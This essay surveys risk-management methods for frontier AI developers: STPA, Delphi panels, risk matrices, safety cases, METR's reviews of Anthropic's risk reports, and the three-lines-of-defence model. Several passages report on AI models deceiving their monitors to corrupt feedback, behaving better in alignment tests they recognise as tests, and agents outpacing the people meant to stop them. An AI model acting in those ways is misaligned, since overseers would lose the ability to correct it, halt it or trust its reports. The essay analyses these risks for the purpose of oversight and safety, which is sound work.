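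A bow-tie would probably show the stop command as a single barrier. A careful analyst could add delay as a degradation factor or include it in the barrier's probability of failure on demand. The study didn't have a second team draw a bow-tie of the same company, so it can't show that such a team would have missed the problem. STPA has the advantage of requiring the analyst to consider the timing of every command, including those nobody suspects.

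### Who is responsible for the command

A decision will also be slow if nobody knows who should make it. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps with a related method, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, designed for systems that exist only as an outline. They combined published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws into one description of how a developer governs its AI, then checked it for missing controllers and feedback.

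They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named person or team responsible:

- maintaining the policy on what the model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents name an executive who can allow temporary deployment before a full audit is complete, but nobody with the matching power to narrow a deployment. The companies may well have filled these roles without saying so publicly, as the authors acknowledge. But outsiders can't check whether anyone is ready to give the stop command.

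The paper also uses the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how safeguards can drift over months as staff grant exceptions and the volume of code grows beyond what reviewers can handle. However, Leveson has argued that this is not a safety analysis method at all.

The study had no operational data, so it can't establish that any of these hazards occurs at a real company. It doesn't rank them, because estimating severity and likelihood would require incident records and other data that developers don't publish. It also acknowledges that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. For example, its tables don't link the late stop to the hazard of an agent that outpaces its overseers, though many analysts surely would. Language models influenced the results too. One drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another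 grouped them into 35 general patterns.

In an earlier study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. He found that it identified human and organisational causes that an unstructured analysis might miss, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown, but he didn't claim that only STPA could find them.

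### Whether STPA is worth the effort

Koessler and Schuett consider complexity the main limitation of STPA, which takes a long time to learn and apply. They also noted in 2023 that it had no standardised procedure, but the engineering body SAE International published a standard in March 2025. Mylius, however, thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Still, a full analysis of a real company would probably produce a great deal of material, since a structure with only three controllers produced 250 scenarios.

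It is less clear whether STPA finds more than other methods. Its inventors claim that it does, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones. Leveson herself says there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, in which a team works through a plant asking what would happen if flows, pressures and other conditions deviated from the design. In many published comparisons, the STPA team was inexperienced or the system was very simple.

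The comparison she considers best comes from a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had examined it before it opened and produced 436 actions, but missed a requirement for a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. Both methods found physical failures such as blocked valves, and the researchers concluded that the methods differed mainly in what HAZOP had not adequately considered. This is useful evidence, but HAZOP was already known to have missed a flaw in this plant, so on that flaw it could not have outperformed STPA. A fairer test would include plants where nobody knew in advance which method had missed something.

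A more basic doubt is whether constraints can bind a very capable AI system. Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to help mostly with controlling AI systems, not with aligning them. Analysts can use the method to record that a model might deceive the people who monitor it, and so corrupt their feedback. But a written constraint that people must always be able to halt the agent doesn't give them the means to do it. If the model understands the situation better than its overseers do, there may be no control structure that satisfies the constraint.

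STPA could still be useful in that case if the company took an unmet constraint as a reason not to proceed. Leveson writes that engineers should never build safety-critical systems from parts whose behaviour they don't understand, and that it would be unethical for her to let people's lives depend on a system whose hazards she couldn't explain. Developers can't yet explain much of what happens inside a large neural network. An STPA that treats the network as one box in a diagram can examine the commands and feedback around it, but it doesn't explain what happens inside.

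Most companies must first decide where to spend limited time. Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow-tie and using STPA to expand on complex issues. A team analysing a coding agent could first draw a bow-tie with the stop command as one of its barriers. The stop command would be a good place to begin using STPA because it depends on a monitor, a queue of alerts, a reviewer and perhaps a manager. A simple limit on how much data the agent can send out might not need STPA.

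## Estimating, ranking and accepting a risk

A bow-tie or an STPA can show a company how an accident might happen, but the company still has to estimate how likely the accident is and decide whether to accept the risk. If the accident has never happened, most of the estimates have to come from experts. The Delphi method collects their opinions without letting the most senior or most talkative person determine the result.

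### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the same questions to every member of a panel, and each member answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then shares the answers and reasons anonymously with the whole panel, and members can revise their answers. The process usually takes two to four rounds and ends when the answers stop changing, even if they still differ.

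Suppose a developer asks five experts how likely it is that an untrained person will culture a dangerous virus with a model's help in the year after release. They answer 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 30%. The expert who said 30% explains that a user could spread the request over several conversations, so that no single message triggers the answer filter. Two of the others hadn't thought of this and raise their estimates. Another expert points out that DNA suppliers screen orders, and the expert who said 30% lowers that estimate. In an open meeting, a junior employee whose estimate was 15 times the median might have kept quiet.

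The method has a reasonable record on ordinary questions. Koessler and Schuett cite a study that checked a panel's forecasts after 30 years and found that the panel had judged 14 of 18 scenarios correctly. Tossing a coin would produce a score at least that high less than 2% of the time, although a forecaster who simply assumed that existing trends would continue might also do better than chance. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright compared Delphi panels with the plain average of individual answers. The panels were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But many of those experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of consulting a group.

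A panel's estimate of a 5% probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is much harder to check. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the panel may have been right or far too pessimistic. Agreement among its members doesn't help much either, since people can move towards the majority because they have learned something or because they dislike being the exception.

### What 272 experts said about AI

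The largest application to AI so far comes from a team led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

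For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level was catastrophic, which meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was lower if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks:

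| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, current practices | Catastrophe within five years, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The definition of catastrophic covers very different events. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so an AI-assisted cyberattack that did as much would count, even if nobody died. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths also values each death at $100,000, whereas American regulators use values above $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Their percentages can't be compared directly with the 12.8% estimate for losing control of AI by 2070, because that estimate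 concerns a single event and a much longer period.

The percentages also can't be combined into an overall risk, because the categories overlap. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. The researchers didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it.

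The study counted a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings of a group's vulnerability where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". For most risks, they agreed that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible for dealing with them.

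The study set no such standard for severity, because each expert answered with a spread of probabilities. The experts mostly agreed on a typical level of harm but differed sharply on the chance of a catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as misalignment. This disagreement makes the averages harder to interpret. For example, if nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 82%, the average is 10%, a figure that none of them believes.

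The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record. They report that the panel's answers are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but that is a wide margin when the question is whether a risk is 1% or 10%.

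MIT's web page on the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2% a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, a hundredth of that figure. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the British limit applies to a single industrial activity and AI is used all over the world. Still, even if the panel overestimated the risk tenfold, the risk would be about ten times the British limit.

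### Risk matrices

A company with dozens of estimates needs to decide which to act on first. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and consequence on the other. The team puts each risk in a cell, and the cell determines what happens next. In a simple version, the team multiplies the two ranks:

| | Minor harm (1) | Moderate harm (2) | Severe harm (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
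| Possible (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Unlikely (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The company might accept risks that score 1 or 2, require a plan for those that score 3 or 4, and refuse to go ahead with anything higher. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices because they let a company compare very different risks and set priorities. They also describe a version that replaces likelihood with the vulnerability of whatever is at stake. This could suit a risk whose probability nobody can estimate. For example, a company may know that it can't recall a stolen model even if it can't say how likely the theft is.

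The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published the best-known critique in 2008, under the title *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each scale at one third and two thirds. A risk with a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34 falls just inside the middle band on both, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. A risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 1 scores 1 × 3 = 3. But the expected losses are:

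0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.12

0.32 × 1 = 0.32

A company that followed the scores would deal first with the risk whose expected loss is almost three times smaller.

A single cell can also contain risks of very different sizes. A risk at (0.66, 0.66) gets the same score of 4 as the one at (0.34, 0.34), though its expected loss is nearly four times as large. The problem is worst in the top category, which often has no upper limit. An accident that killed a million people and one that killed everyone would both be "severe", although the second would kill about 8,000 times as many.

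Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when severe risks are rare and mild ones are common, and that following them can then be worse than choosing at random. Many AI risks fit this pattern. Chatbots give people wrong information every minute, while more severe harms, such as someone using a chatbot to start a pandemic, have not yet happened.

Defenders reply that a matrix is meant for sorting risks and starting a discussion, and that anyone who wants a precise ranking should use another method. The estimates are often too uncertain for the difference between 0.32 and 0.34 to mean anything. Cox proposed rules for designing matrices and advised using them with caution, but didn't call for companies to abandon them.

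Scales also work better if each band covers a tenfold range and the team adds the ranks instead of multiplying them. The score then approximates the logarithm of the expected loss. A risk can still score one point lower than another whose expected loss is up to ten times smaller, but if the scores differ by two points, the risk with the higher score always has the larger expected loss. Such a scale would also avoid the main fault of FMEA's risk priority number, which ranked students' frustration above a possible epidemic. Nijs Jan Duijm, who reviewed the design of risk matrices in 2015, suggested plotting risks on continuous scales instead, which removes the cells.

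This addresses the complaint about arithmetic fairly well. It leaves open where a company should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and whether the people who want to release a product should draw it.

### Safety cases

In some industries the operator has to convince someone else that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator does this with a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence such as tests or calculations. In the virology example, the main claim might be that releasing the model won't materially help an untrained person culture a dangerous virus. The developer could support it by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that the filters reliably stop users from getting that knowledge.

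British nuclear operators must have a safety case for every stage of a plant's life, and the regulator can refuse permission if it isn't convinced. Air traffic control organisations in Europe write safety cases for changes to their systems. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case can fail if its writers have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

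Anthropic has published the closest equivalents among AI developers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

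Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much more like a safety case. Its section on misalignment sets out eight numbered claims, several with supporting claims, followed by a list of limitations and an overall assessment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide. The third is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. The sixth is that if they did have such a misalignment, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

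This layout shows which claims matter most. Since the sixth is fairly weak, the conclusion depends heavily on the first and third. One of the four arguments for the third is that earlier Anthropic models showed no sign of such a misalignment. This resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod's 30 years of flight, although Anthropic also relies on its training methods and on tests of the current models.

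### What METR's reviews found

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

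So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. This will matter more as the models improve, because an argument based on their limited capabilities no longer holds once they become capable enough. Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts of the case that METR found least convincing.

METR had raised similar objections before. In March, METR (2026) criticised the strength of the reasoning in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and noted that the model might have behaved better in alignment tests because it could tell they were tests. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed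 that this risk had still been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

These reviews differ from a regulator's approval. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it didn't remove anything. Anthropic has since given METR more access, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

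An outside reviewer may see much more evidence than the public does. Anthropic shared extensive internal data with METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, as METR acknowledges, often had more than one plausible reading.

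In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to try to verify developers' safety cases. She says companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Cotra works with METR on such investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. Writing a safety case could still be useful in the meantime, because a numbered claim is easier to challenge than a general assurance. But Cotra is right that no one can check a claim without an agreed way to test it.

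The biggest difference from nuclear power is that nobody outside Anthropic has to accept the case before the company uses a model. Anthropic also sets the thresholds, and its August report lists changes to two of them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an argument about the company's safety policy between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that the latest version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about a risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under such a policy, a critical review may embarrass the company but doesn't automatically require it to slow down or stop.

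### Three lines of defence

As long as AI developers make these decisions themselves, their internal organisation matters a great deal. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that they adopt a model common in banking and other industries. The first line is the research and product teams, whose managers are responsible for the risks their work creates. The second is specialists in risk management and compliance, who advise those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board of directors, so that it doesn't depend on the executives it assesses.

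Schuett argues that the model could reveal risks that nobody is responsible for, improve safety practices that don't work, and give the board a source of information other than management. For example, the engineers who run a coding agent would be responsible for giving the command that stops it. The risk team might set a ten-minute limit and ask for proof that the engineers can meet it. The auditors could then run an unannounced drill and tell the board how long it took. This would also expose gaps like the one in developers' published governance documents, which named nobody responsible for pausing an AI model.

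The evidence for the three lines model is weak. The main argument for it is that many industries consider it good practice, which doesn't show that companies using it have fewer accidents. Banks had widely adopted it before the scandals that led the British parliament to set up a commission on banking standards. In 2013 the commission concluded that the three lines had created a false sense of security, because responsibilities were blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money.

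An AI company could have the same problem. The people in all three lines work for one employer, so pressure to release a model before a competitor could weaken all three lines at once, just as a common cause can defeat several barriers in a bow-tie. Saeri and colleagues have a similar worry about society as a whole. Their experts gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments, but competition can push developers to cut precautions and lobby governments for weaker rules.

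### What developers report using

Of the practices in this section, the use of structured risk arguments with outside review is the most clearly documented in developers' public reports. In addition to Anthropic's reports, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment gives outsiders some comparable information about the four companies, but Cotra says no company has yet made public safety claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI.

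There is less public evidence that AI companies use the other techniques. Koessler and Schuett assumed in 2023 that some companies already used some of the techniques they recommended, and they mention a risk matrix that Microsoft had published for harms to society. Academics, however, ran the large Delphi study, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks them to assign separate responsibility for managing risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for giving the board assurance about it. These commitments are close to Schuett's three lines model, but they don't show whether a risk officer or auditor at any of the three companies has ever delayed a release.
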